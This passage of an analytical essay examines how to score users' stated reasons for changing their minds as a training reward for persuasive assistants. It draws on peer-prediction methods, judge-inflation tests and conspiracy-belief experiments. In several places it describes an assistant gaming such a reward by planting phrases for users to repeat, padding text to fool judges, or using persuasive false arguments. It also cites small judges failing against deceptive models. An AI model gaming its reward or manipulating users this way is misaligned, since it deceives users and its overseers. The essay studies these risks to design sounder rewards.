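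| Owen | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pilar | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hamid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Greta | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Owen and Greta now score zero, as they should. Pilar still scores highest, because a reason the assistant supplied matches best, and neither correction changes that.

Hamid's loss is harder to defend. The vans were his best reason for not changing his mind, and he kept it because nothing the assistant said had answered it. Deleting old reasons makes sense when a user reports a change, since a belief they already held can't easily explain the change. But when a user hasn't changed their mind, the developer may want to know about an old reason that survived the conversation. So it would be better to apply the second correction only to users who report a change. Ma and colleagues' annotators kept a similar record, carrying each of a person's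 objections forward until someone had addressed it.

The second correction also needs a matcher that can tell agreement from disagreement. Ruth first assumed that most customers drive and need the parking, but ended by writing that if they mostly walk, losing the parking matters less. Because the two statements share a subject and most of their vocabulary, a matcher that only measures word or embedding similarity might treat the second as a repeat of the first and delete the example's clearest evidence that she changed her mind.

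### What peer prediction adds

Long before language models existed, economists studied a version of this problem, which was how to pay more for honest and careful opinions when nobody can check them. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, trace one answer, peer prediction, to work published in 2005. Two people assess the same thing separately, and each earns more the better their report predicts the other's. Each person earns the most by being honest if they expect the other to be honest too.

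The original method required the buyer to know in advance how people's opinions are correlated. Later versions either estimated this from many similar tasks or had people predict what others would say, but they worked best with ratings or multiple-choice answers. Language models made it practical to score free text, because they can estimate how probable one passage is given another. Lu and colleagues used this to score reviews of restaurants and academic papers.

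GEM, the method in the table of correlations, turns the idea into a measure of mutual information, which is how much knowing one text reveals about another. For texts x and y, it calculates

log Pr(y given x) − log Pr(y)

To score reasons, x would be the assistant's arguments and y the user's reason. The probabilities in this example are unrealistically large to keep the arithmetic simple. If a model gives Ruth's reason a probability of one in a million without the arguments and one in a thousand with them, her score is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If it gives Greta's reason one in a thousand without them and one in 500 with them, her score is log 2, or about 0.7. Like the first correction, the formula subtracts how expected the reason was without the arguments.

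GEM-S goes further by giving the model a synopsis in both terms, so that a text earns nothing for what the synopsis already implies. With the topic and the user's earlier reasons as the synopsis, one formula would make both corrections:

log Pr(reason given arguments, topic and earlier reasons) − log Pr(reason given topic and earlier reasons)

The choice of synopsis can change whether models or humans score higher. Xu and colleagues compared language models' reviews of conference papers with human reviews. When the synopsis was only the paper's abstract, several large models scored above the human average. When it also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. The researchers suspect that the models had been getting credit for repeating what the authors said.

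Robertson and Koyejo's method is simpler and even closer to the first correction. They show a language model two texts and ask whether both come from the same source. Some pairs are real and some are shuffled. The score is

share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1

A developer could pair each reason with the user's own transcript and with someone else's on the same topic, then have a model label each pair as real or shuffled. If the model correctly labels 85% of the real pairs and 70% of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.85 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.55. If the reasons are too generic for the model to beat chance, the score is about zero.

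These methods come with proofs that they reward honesty under certain conditions, but the proofs wouldn't carry over to a reason scorer. Xu and colleagues assume that the two texts are independent once the task is fixed, as when two reviewers read the same paper separately, but a user has read everything the assistant wrote. Robertson and Koyejo's guarantee covers someone who reworks their own answer, since reworking can't add information about the other text. It doesn't cover someone who adds material purely to increase the overlap, as an assistant would by planting a sentence for Pilar to repeat. Robertson and Koyejo say they haven't tested an agent that sets out to do this.

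There is some evidence that peer prediction can work as a training reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) started with a model with 8 billion parameters that malicious training had made less truthful. They scored answers by how well they predicted other models' answers, then trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model doing the scoring had only 0.135 billion parameters. However, they trained on a fixed set of 120,000 pairs of answers, so the model couldn't keep trying new answers until it found ones that exploited the scorer, as it could in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their main proof also assumes that all participants start with the same expectations. They relax this assumption for a large and varied pool of participants, but that result doesn't cover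 a single user and a single assistant.

### How automated judges go wrong

GPT-4o with a rubric agreed best with the instructor's grades, but its scores were also easy to inflate. In a separate test on 300 conference papers, Xu and colleagues altered human reviews and measured how the scores changed. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.11 standard deviations. Having a language model reword the reviews without changing their meaning raised them by 0.10 to 0.19, and replacing real reviews with ones a model had invented from the papers' abstracts raised them by 0.72. GEM and GEM-S scores did not rise significantly in any of these tests.

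The clearest evidence about fluency comes from another pair of tests. Deleting every other sentence of a review lowered GPT-4o's scores by 1.29 standard deviations. When a model filled the gaps with plausible text in the same style, the scores fell by only 0.42. The model may have guessed some of the missing content correctly, but the fluent text seems to have hidden much of the loss.

Robertson and Koyejo tested judges on summaries, translations and peer reviews from about 30 simulated writers for each task. Some writers did the job faithfully, while others distorted the content or made little effort. When a judge had to pick the better of two peer reviews without seeing the original paper, it tended to pick the bad one. In one example, a news summary written to include a conspiracy theory scored higher than the human reference summary.

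They also made changes that don't affect the meaning, such as switching the case of every fifth letter or inserting short codes at regular intervals. They measured each method by how often it ranked a pair of faithful summaries above a pair with one bad summary, where 0.5 is guessing. On summaries of Reddit posts, a judge that could see the original post scored between 0.54 and 0.67 after these changes, and a judge that couldn't scored about 0.5. Asking the same model the "same source?" question scored between 0.71 and 0.76, compared with 0.77 before the changes. But on two of the ten tasks, a judge that could see the original separated good work from bad more clearly than the question did.

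The changes raised the "same source?" scores by 0.03 to 0.11, even though the method still ranked texts fairly well. An assistant rewarded on these scores could gain the increase without producing anything better. The first correction offers some protection. If padding makes a judge give Owen's reason 0.3 instead of 0.1 against every transcript, the subtraction still leaves him with zero. The correction doesn't protect against a stock phrase that appears only in the user's own transcript.

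The judge's size also matters when it assesses a stronger model. Qiu and colleagues found that judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. This is a problem for developers, who have good reason to use a small, cheap judge on millions of conversations. Xu and colleagues, and Robertson and Koyejo, mostly used GPT-4o or its smaller version as the judge. Newer judges may be harder to fool, but a newer assistant would also be better at fooling them.

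### Users the scorer treats unfairly

Some users who understood the argument will still score badly. In the bicycle-lane conversation, for example, "They walk" is a good reason and names the argument that changed the user's mind. But GEM's formula adds up a contribution from each word, so a two-word answer can't score high. Dividing by length would help, though it would also favour a short copied slogan. In Bar-Haim and colleagues' data, arguments that matched no key point averaged about 16 words and punctuation marks, compared with 19 for those that matched one and 24 for those that matched several. The arguments without a match were also of lower quality, so their length may not be why they failed to match.

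People writing in a second language probably get unfairly low scores too, given how much judges like fluent text. To reduce the effect of style, GEM uses a language model to reword and summarise every text before scoring it. The correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.43 with this step and 0.30 without it, which suggests that style does distort the scores. Rewording reasons before scoring them might also help second-language writers, but a model that tidies up "people foot, not car, so ok" may supply a link between walking and parking that the user never made. The scorer would then credit the user with the model's reasoning.

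Users who reason beyond the arguments presented may score worst. Suppose the argument about walking makes someone realise that they haven't driven to their own high street in years, which the assistant never mentioned, and this realisation changes their mind. They may score near zero if they give only this reason, and giving it alongside the walking argument lowers their average from 0.9 to about 0.45, so they would score higher by leaving it out. Scoring only the best-matching reason would prevent that drop, but it would also let a user list ten reasons and be rewarded for the one that happens to match.

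A developer could instead set unmatched reasons aside and credit them separately. Bar-Haim and colleagues suggest a similar use of key points, to find arguments nobody expected. But annotators confirmed only about a third of the unmatched labels they checked, so many of these apparently original reasons would be the assistant's own arguments in different words. A person, or at least a second judge, would have to check them before the assistant was rewarded.

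## Checking stated reasons by experiment: conspiracy believers and an AI

A user can give a reason that matches an argument even though that argument didn't change their mind. One way to test whether arguments matter is to have an AI try to persuade people without using any. If their beliefs change as much as they would with arguments, the arguments weren't the cause, whatever people write afterwards. Researchers have run this test on people who believe conspiracy theories, and also asked many of them to explain what had or hadn't persuaded them.

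### How the conversations work

The procedure dates from 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tried it on 2,190 believers. It has four steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible, then the evidence or experiences that led them to it.
2. A language model restates the belief in one sentence. The participant rates their confidence that the sentence is true, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).
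3. An AI receives the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to talk them out of the belief. The two exchange three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
4. The participant rates the same sentence again.

The researchers left out anyone who described no conspiracy belief or who first rated their belief below 50. A comparison group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. In the first of the two main experiments, belief fell 16.8 points further among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points.

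This procedure records people's reasons before the conversation and measures how much their beliefs change instead of whether they concede, both of which a reward based on reasons would need. But the second rating only records the change people report, and the 2024 result doesn't establish what caused that change. The AI was well informed, polite, tireless and apparently neutral, and any of these could have mattered.

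### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments, with 2,193 people in total, to try to find the cause. The first had 1,290 participants, who started with an average belief of 81.8. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight versions of the procedure, all using GPT-4.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
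|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argues against the belief with evidence | 10.9 |
| No Facts | The AI has to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI has to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
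| Adversarial | Participants learn that they will be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants give the first rating before describing their evidence | 10.3 |

Only No Facts differed credibly from the baseline. Its instructions banned counterevidence, alternative explanations and appeals to critical thinking, but the AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The AI mostly used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It asked one person who believed that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, and that person's rating stayed at 60. No Facts conversations contained 0.7 specific, checkable claims on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

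Even the 3.8 points may overstate what the AI achieved without arguments, because the first experiment had no comparison group. In the second experiment, the comparison group chatted about pets, firefighters or medical care and still lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

The second experiment had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2. Belief fell 14.6 points after the full conversation and 11.8 after a single tailored message with no chance to reply. The researchers estimate that the single message produced 79% of the full effect. One message can't wear anyone down over several rounds, so fatigue of the kind that made Owen concede probably explains little of the change. A wish to please the AI doesn't seem to explain much either. People who lower their ratings to be agreeable would presumably do so more when they know the AI's goal, yet belief fell, if anything, slightly less in the Overt version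 than in the baseline.

### What participants said had moved them

In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants to explain their second rating in a sentence or two, though participants could skip the question. If a participant's rating had fallen at all, they asked "what about the AI's comments you found persuasive". If it had stayed the same or risen, they asked why the participant had not found the comments persuasive.

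The wording of the questions influences the answers. Someone whose rating fell from 80 to 79 has to say what was persuasive, even if nothing was. Both questions are also about the AI's comments, so they do little to encourage someone whose rating changed for another reason to mention it, such as noticing a gap in their own account while typing it out.

To sort the answers, Costello and colleagues drew up 15 codes, six for praise and nine for criticism. One researcher listed themes from the answers, a language model independently did the same, and the team merged the lists. GPT-4o then judged, separately for each code, whether it applied to each answer. Its input included whether the person's belief had fallen, but not which version of the conversation they had been through.

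The main analysis leaves out No Facts and covers 584 people whose belief fell and 474 whose belief didn't. Those who moved mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Across both groups, 34.5% cited facts or logic, or about 366 people. At most 53 of them were people who hadn't moved, because only 11.2% of that group praised anything. As a rough estimate from these published totals, then, between 313 and 366 of the 584 who moved cited facts or logic, or 54% to 63%, and at least a third gave some other answer.

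The code is also broad. It covers any mention of data, statistics, logic or common sense, and any remark that the AI had dealt with the person's doubts. "It was logical" would count, but would score almost nothing on a reason-match measure because it doesn't identify an argument. About 5% of people whose belief fell mentioned one particular argument, that a large conspiracy would be impossible to hide. The coding therefore shows the kinds of reasons people credited, but a developer would need much more detail to match each reason to an argument.

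People whose beliefs hadn't changed complained of thin evidence, a lack of depth, bias towards an official story, or the use of an AI at all. One wrote, "I wanted their sources." Some said they had agreed with the AI all along, although it had argued against them.

Ratings and explanations sometimes conflicted. Some people whose rating had dropped slightly denied being persuaded, while some whose rating hadn't moved called the AI persuasive or said they had made a mistake with the slider. Among people whose belief fell, 22% of those who moved 20 points or less criticised the AI, compared with 6% of those who moved further. A developer could therefore trust a reason more when it comes with a large change than with a small one.

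When the researchers read the answers that didn't fit the pattern, they found that GPT-4o made recurring mistakes. It sometimes recorded praise for evidence when a person had written that there was no evidence. It also mistook people restating their own theory for people repeating details that had persuaded them. A reason scorer could make both mistakes. Deleting reasons that the user gave before the conversation, as suggested in the previous section, would help with the second.

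### What the agreement supports

The explanations are weak evidence by themselves, because "the facts convinced me" is a respectable thing to write and people might write it whatever had changed their minds. The experiment provides an independent test. Removing the facts and reasoning reduced the effect by about two-thirds, whereas it should have made little difference if they hadn't mattered much. The two could easily have disagreed, so their agreement is good evidence that the stated reasons were broadly right for the group as a whole.

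The explanations also changed when the arguments were missing. Only 5.2% of people in No Facts cited facts or logic, compared with 34.5% elsewhere, and 24.1% complained that the AI had strayed off topic or stayed superficial, compared with 4.3%. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because people whose views hadn't changed were asked one that invited complaints, and there were probably more of them in No Facts. Still, participants don't seem to have been giving a stock answer regardless of what the AI wrote.

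Some people whose belief had fallen praised the AI's patient or non-confrontational tone. But in the Just-the-Facts version, the AI put much less effort into building rapport, and belief fell about as much as in the baseline. Participants may have valued the courtesy without needing it, or it may have mattered only to a few. Either way, the average effect doesn't necessarily depend on a feature that people mention in their explanations.

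The same evidence can't show whether any one person's stated reason is what changed their mind, because each participant went through only one version and nobody knows what they would have done in another. In the baseline, 16.5% of those who started above 50 ended below it, compared with 5.7% in No Facts. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so roughly 5.7% of the baseline group would probably have crossed the midpoint without facts too. They could make up as much as about a third of those who did cross (5.7 ÷ 16.5 ≈ 0.35), though this estimate is rough because the 5.7% is only seven people. Anyone in the baseline who would have crossed without facts still read plenty of them, and could sincerely have credited one in the same words as everyone else.

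One participant in the No Facts condition believed that the government was hiding the truth about UFO sightings. The AI compared such mysteries to childhood stories of hidden treasure, and the participant's rating fell from 85 to 10. If the same person had been assigned to the baseline condition and written that the evidence was convincing, a reader could not have told from that statement that a story might have been just as persuasive.

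The experiment makes it reasonable to treat stated reasons as informative on average, at least for this kind of conversation. But a developer training an assistant usually needs a score for each conversation, and rewarding each stated reason as if it were the true cause requires a much stronger assumption.

### Giving up the evidence but keeping the theory

A person can also give a true reason for a change that is smaller than it looks. Suppose a participant believes that explosives brought down the Twin Towers, and cites the molten steel in the rubble. The AI restates this as "Explosives brought down the Twin Towers, as the molten steel shows," and then explains the steel. The participant might lower their rating of that sentence by 30 points because the part about the steel is wrong, but remain just as sure about the explosives. The reason they give would still match the AI's argument.

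The researchers tested for this in the Abstracted Summary version, where they told the summarising model to leave out specific evidence unless it was integral to the theory. The participant in this example would therefore have rated something like "Explosives brought down the Twin Towers." If people had mainly been giving up their evidence, the fall should have been smaller than the 10.9 points in the baseline. It was 13.3 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

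This is good evidence against a purely narrow concession, but the two versions of the sentence may not have differed much, because under the standard instructions the model was already supposed to focus on the basic assertion and not on the evidence for it. A separate check in the 2024 study avoids this problem. For 303 participants, the chosen theory closely resembled an item in a standard questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs, which they had filled in before and after the conversation. Belief in those items, whose wording was not based on the participants' own evidence, fell 12.0 points more than in the comparison group.

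However, most people still believed the theory, only less strongly. The average baseline participant in *Just the Facts* ended at 69.6, still on the believing side. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* made the same point about the 2024 experiments. Many of the 584 explanations are therefore reasons for becoming less sure, and a developer who read them as reasons for abandoning a belief would overstate the change.

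### When deferring is reasonable

Rewarding only people who can repeat an argument seems unfair to those who sensibly take a reliable source's word. A sixth user in the bicycle-lane example, Tomas, might write, "It clearly knows the research better than I do, so I'll go with its answer." His message would score about as low as Owen's "you made some good points", even though most people accept a dentist's view of a tooth on the same basis.

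The probabilities can justify a large change. Tomas starts out 80% confident that bicycle lanes hurt shops, and the assistant tells him they don't. If he knows that the assistant gets 95% of such questions right, whichever way the truth lies, Bayes' rule gives his new confidence as

(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

His confidence should drop from 80% to 17% even if he hears no arguments. If the assistant is right only 60% of the time, it should drop only to 73%. His sentence would be equally sincere in both cases, so the developer could not use it to tell which case he was in.

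Trust in AI seems to increase the effect of the conspiracy conversations without being necessary for it. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, covering 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale beforehand. Each extra point of trust was associated with 2.1 more points of belief change. But the treatment still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, compared with 17.4 among those one standard deviation above.

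No Facts also tests whether participants deferred to the AI. The AI still told them that the theory was false, and the researchers introduced it in the same words, as an advanced and neutral AI. If its verdict alone had been enough to persuade them, belief should have fallen by much more than 3.8 points. The test may understate deference, though, because an AI that talks about hidden treasure when asked about UFOs may not seem reliable.

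Other experiments varied how people saw the source. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect holds when people think the AI is a human expert. This rules out a special faith in machines as the explanation, but participants may still have been deferring to an expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. Distrust can still make a source less persuasive, even when it offers arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that its stronger treatment made people less likely to call the model persuasive, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

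Being convinced by facts is hard to separate from deferring to the AI. For example, the AI claimed that, according to a US government institute, the steel in the towers reached 1,000°C. Few participants could have checked this during an eight-minute conversation. Someone who writes that the facts about the steel convinced them can repeat that reason, but they are also taking the AI's word for the temperature. This may be one reason why trust makes the arguments work better. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) also says it is unclear how much of the effect comes from reliance on the chatbot.

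The objection is right that Tomas may be entirely reasonable, but that doesn't mean a developer should reward the assistant for his deference. Deferring is sensible only if the source is reliable, and the developer can't take the assistant's reliability for granted during training. Asking for an argument gives the developer something to check that doesn't depend on the assistant's reputation.

That is a reason to leave Tomas's conversation out of the training data, or to score it by checking the assistant's answer against independent evidence, but not to score it as a failure. A score of zero would teach the assistant to avoid users who trust it, or to press them for reasons they don't need.

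### Small effects and bundled causes

The first experiment could reliably detect only large differences. For each version that matched the baseline, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. If warmth or apparent neutrality contributed 3 points, the experiment would probably have missed it. The results for the Overt version don't rule out that telling people about the AI's aim removes slightly more than half of the effect. "No credible difference" therefore means that no single one of these features was essential for a large effect, though each may still have contributed to it.

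No Facts also removed the AI's evidence, reasoning, alternative explanations and nearly all of its sources at once. The AI cited a credible source in 2% of its first messages, compared with 80% in the baseline. It also added stories and emotional appeals, which may have irritated people. Length probably doesn't explain the weak result, since the AI wrote an average of 829 words in No Facts conversations and only 588 in the successful Concise ones.

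The ban on reasoning wasn't fully effective either. One No Facts message made an argument by asking a participant to think how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then to imagine a global group doing so for centuries. The participant's rating fell from 75 to 50. Lapses like this would make the remaining effect of No Facts look larger than it should.

The researchers analysed the AI's messages to try to find which features changed people's beliefs. Belief fell further when GPT-4o rated the AI's first message higher for factual rebuttal or for citing sources and experts. Ratings for rapport and storytelling showed no such link. But when the researchers counted individual claims across both experiments, the number of specific, checkable facts was not associated with belief change. Belief did fall a further 1.5 points for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of claims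 about what would follow if the theory were true, such as the point that a faked moon landing would require thousands of people to keep a secret for 50 years.

These are only correlations, because the AI chose its claims in response to each person. Still, they suggest that if a developer read that facts persuade people and rewarded the assistant for including more of them, its replies might get longer without persuading anyone.

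### Running the same test on an assistant

A developer could use the same method to audit a reward based on stated reasons. In a small random share of conversations, the assistant would state its view without arguments. This would test deference more cleanly than No Facts, because the assistant wouldn't use stories in place of facts. If these users changed their views as much as other users did, the reasons the others gave would deserve little credit, however well they matched the transcript.

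Withholding one argument at a time would test more specific reasons. In the bicycle-lane example, the AI could avoid telling half of the users that most customers arrive on foot. If those users' beliefs changed much less than the others', Ruth's explanation would be more believable. If they changed just as much, her explanation could still be true, because another argument might have replaced the missing one. That may have happened in the Concise conversations, where the AI made about a third fewer claims with no detectable loss of effect.

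These tests need many users. The first experiment had 333 people in the baseline and between 127 and 164 in each of the other versions. Detecting a difference of 3 points instead of 6 would take about four times as many people in each version, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference. The developer would also have to repeat the test as training changed the assistant, and deliberately give some users a worse answer.

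The size of the gap between the two kinds of conversation would make a poor reward. An assistant could widen the gap by improving its arguments, but also by stating its view so weakly in the conversations without arguments that nobody believed it. Using a fixed model for those conversations would prevent this, but the assistant could still widen the gap with persuasive false arguments.

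## Measuring confidence in related propositions

Withholding arguments from some users can show what changes people's minds on average, but not whether a particular user took in an argument. To check that, a developer can ask the user to rate related propositions, some of which should change in rating and others stay the same if the user took in the argument. In the bicycle-lane example, the developer predicted only which way each rating should go, but a developer can also use probability theory to predict how far.

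### How far one argument should move a belief

Let H be "bicycle lanes hurt shops" and R be "most customers drive". A user starts out 80% confident in H. They think R is 80% likely if H is true and 30% likely if H is false, so their overall confidence in R is

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.70

By Bayes' rule, the same numbers give H a probability of 0.64 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.91 if most customers drive, and 0.16 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.53 if they don't.

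Argument 1, that most customers arrive on foot, now cuts the user's confidence in R to 0.20. If it gives them no reason to change the two conditional probabilities, their confidence in H should become

0.20 × 0.91 + 0.80 × 0.53 ≈ 0.61

This rule is called Jeffrey conditioning, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It extends Bayes' rule to evidence that makes a claim more or less likely without settling it. Philosophers call the assumption that the conditional probabilities stay the same "rigidity".

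A user who reports 0.40 for H has conceded more than argument 1 supports. Even complete certainty that most customers don't drive would lower their confidence in H only to 0.53. The rest of the change must have another source, such as a different argument, trust in the assistant, or a wish to be agreeable.

The change also shrinks from one claim to the next. R fell by 50 points but H by only 19, because each point off R takes 0.91 − 0.53 = 0.38 points off H. Suppose the user thinks a shop on the street is 40% likely to close within two years if H is true and 20% likely if it isn't. Their confidence that it will close should then fall by about 4 points, a change that imprecise slider placement could easily hide. A developer should therefore ask about the premises of an argument and its closest consequences.

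These ratings can also help check a stated reason. The table shows four users who all lower H from 0.80 to 0.61.

| What moved the user | R afterwards | H, if most customers drive |
|---|---|---|
| Argument 1: customers arrive on foot | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Argument 2: sales held up on comparable streets | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Argument 3: parking can move to side streets | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Nothing: the user is being agreeable | 0.70 | 0.91 |

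Argument 2 is direct evidence about H, so R falls only because R is more likely if H is true. Argument 3 doesn't change R but weakens its link to H, since drivers can park round the corner. The agreeable user has changed only their rating of H, although their other answers still imply 0.80 for H. If a user credits argument 1 but leaves R at 0.70, the reason they gave doesn't fit their ratings, even if it matches the transcript well.

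Without the last column, the agreeable user would look exactly like someone persuaded by argument 3. A developer who wants to tell them apart has to ask a conditional question, such as "If most customers did drive, how likely is it that the lanes would hurt shops?" This is harder than giving an ordinary rating, and many users may answer carelessly.

### Scoring the size of the change

Under S, a user who moved every related claim twice as far as Ruth would earn twice her score. A stricter score compares each reported change with a predicted one:

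fit = 1 − (total gap between reported and predicted changes) ÷ (total size of predicted changes)

Suppose the developer predicts that accepting argument 1 will make a user 25 points less confident in the claim about cafés losing customers, 15 points more confident in the claim about wider pavements, and no more or less confident in the claim about cyclists' injuries.

| User | Cafés | Pavements | Injuries | S | Fit |
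|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −30 | +20 | 0 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Moves twice as far as Ruth | −60 | +40 | 0 | 50 | −0.50 |
| Nudges every slider in the assistant's favour | −20 | +20 | +20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Owen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The fit score removes the reward for overshooting, but it still rates the third user too highly. Adding a second claim in which confidence should not change would help. If this user also changed their confidence in that claim by 20 points, their fit would fall to −0.25.

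These predictions assume that the user accepted the argument, so Hamid, who had good grounds for rejecting it, would score poorly. The developer could instead start from each user's own new rating of R and check whether the other ratings are consistent with it. Hamid would then pass, but so would someone who ignored the conversation and changed no ratings. An assistant rewarded only for consistency would have no reason to argue, so the consistency test works better as a check on a stated reason than as a reward by itself.

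### When the links change too

Rigidity fails whenever an argument changes how the user connects two claims, as argument 3 does. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) argues that rigid updating is also wrong when people learn both that something is true and something about how it came to be true. In the bicycle-lane example, suppose customers don't drive, either because they live nearby or because they come by bus. If the lane would displace the bus stop, the second explanation should make H more likely than the first does, although R is equally false in both cases.

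In a long conversation, a user may receive several pieces of uncertain evidence in a row. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, shows that following the rule isn't always safe for such sequences, even when rigidity holds and none of the observations is misleading. Later evidence can also undermine earlier evidence. In the standard example, someone sees a jelly bean that looks red, then notices that the light is red. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* defends the rule against the charge that it can't handle this case, but recommends applying it to particular propositions rather than to a person's whole set of beliefs. This restriction suits a developer, who would ask about only a few propositions.

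It is also unclear whether people revise their beliefs in anything like this way. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people a general rule, a fact, and new information that conflicted with the two together. For example, the rule might be that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, the fact that a certain person is worried, and the new information that this person is concentrating well. People could restore consistency by deciding that the person wasn't worried after all, or by changing the rule, perhaps because people with good ways of coping can still concentrate.

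In the first experiment, 62 people explained the conflicts in their own words, and 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed a rule. In the second, 60 people received an explanation and described how they would revise their beliefs, and 86% of the revisions changed a rule or more than two statements. The researchers call such revisions non-minimal because a rule carries more information than a single fact. That label is debatable because the classical theory of belief revision treats changing a rule and changing a fact as equally good. The explanations in the second experiment described exceptions to the rules, and participants learned that the explanations came from a trustworthy source, so changing the rule was the natural response.

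The third experiment is more informative because it replaced each general rule with several specific cases and counted how many statements people changed. The 60 participants changed more statements than they needed to in 67% of revisions. They made 2.14 changes on average in the simplest problems, where one would have been enough, and 3.81 in the hardest, where two would have been.

This makes the user who reports 0.40 harder to judge. Perhaps they were being agreeable. But they may also have worked out an explanation of their own, such as that shops depend on their regulars and regulars will come however they have to. If that lowers H to 0.60 when most customers drive and 0.35 when they don't, then

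0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.40

and their answers are perfectly consistent. A large change is therefore a reason to ask the user more, but not enough to mark the concession as insincere.

### Whether real changes of mind spread

The best evidence of spillover after a conversation with an AI comes from the first of the conspiracy experiments that Costello and colleagues published in 2024. Before and after the conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire on 15 well-known theories, such as that the moon landings were faked. The researchers left out any theory that a language model identified as matching the one the participant had chosen to discuss.

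Average belief in the remaining theories fell by 3.05 points among people who had argued with the AI about their own theory, and rose by 1.64 points in the comparison group. The effect was larger for theories that participants had believed at the start, which fell by 9.39 points, compared with 3.32 in the comparison group. Ratings chosen for being high tend to fall when people give them again, so the comparison group's drop should be subtracted. That leaves about 6 points, roughly a third of the 16.8-point effect on the theory they had discussed. Two months later, the difference between the groups was still 5.3 points.

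The researchers also included three real conspiracies, among them the CIA's MK Ultra experiments and the tobacco industry's deception about smoking. If people had become better at judging evidence, belief in the false theories should have fallen while belief in the true ones held steady. The gap between the two widened by 1.5 points more than in the comparison group, but this difference just missed statistical significance (p = .056).

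Belief in the undiscussed false theories fell by about 4.7 points relative to the comparison group, so that gap should have widened by about as much if belief in the true ones hadn't moved. Because the gap is small, belief in the true conspiracies must have fallen too, by roughly 3 points. Some of the spillover therefore looks like general doubt about conspiracies. The researchers suggest another possible reason. People rated the three true items in a list of mostly false ones and may have answered them all in much the same way.

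General doubt could still be a reasonable response. Someone who learns that thousands of people can rarely keep a secret should become less sure of any large plot, including a real one they know little about, such as MK Ultra. MK Ultra is therefore a related proposition for that argument, but a control for an argument about the temperature at which steel weakens, which shouldn't change the person's confidence in it. A developer needs to know which arguments the assistant used before choosing the controls.

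Studies of political opinion have mostly found no spillover. Political scientists distinguish between views that tend to be held together and views that change together, and call the second pattern "dynamic constraint". In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments on members of the public and on political elites. They found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people who did tend to hold those views together. The article's *Errata* corrects nine misstatements but confirms that the pooled effect on related attitudes was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

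*Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports a similar result from a preregistered experiment with 2,414 people in the United States. Reading facts about income inequality or social mobility strongly changed participants' beliefs about that subject but not about the other. Some participants also received an explicit cue that the two issues were connected, so they hadn't simply overlooked a possible link. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, a review of this research, offers "cognitive intractability" as one explanation, meaning roughly that working out what a new fact implies for every connected belief takes too much effort.

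These findings conflict less than they seem to. Conspiracy theories share a premise, that powerful people can carry out large plots in secret, and the AI often argued against it. Two political attitudes can go together merely because the same party supports both, in which case changing one is no reason to change the other. Effects also shrink with distance, as in the bicycle-lane arithmetic, so even a perfectly rational person would change their confidence in distant claims only slightly. But the result on inequality and mobility is harder to explain in these ways, because the facts about the two are fairly closely connected.

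The main risk for a developer is missing real changes of mind. A user can be persuaded about shops without ever thinking about what that means for cafés, and a reward based on spillover would treat that user like Owen. It would probably also favour assistants whose users readily work out implications, or assistants that work them out for the user.

### Predicting which beliefs should move

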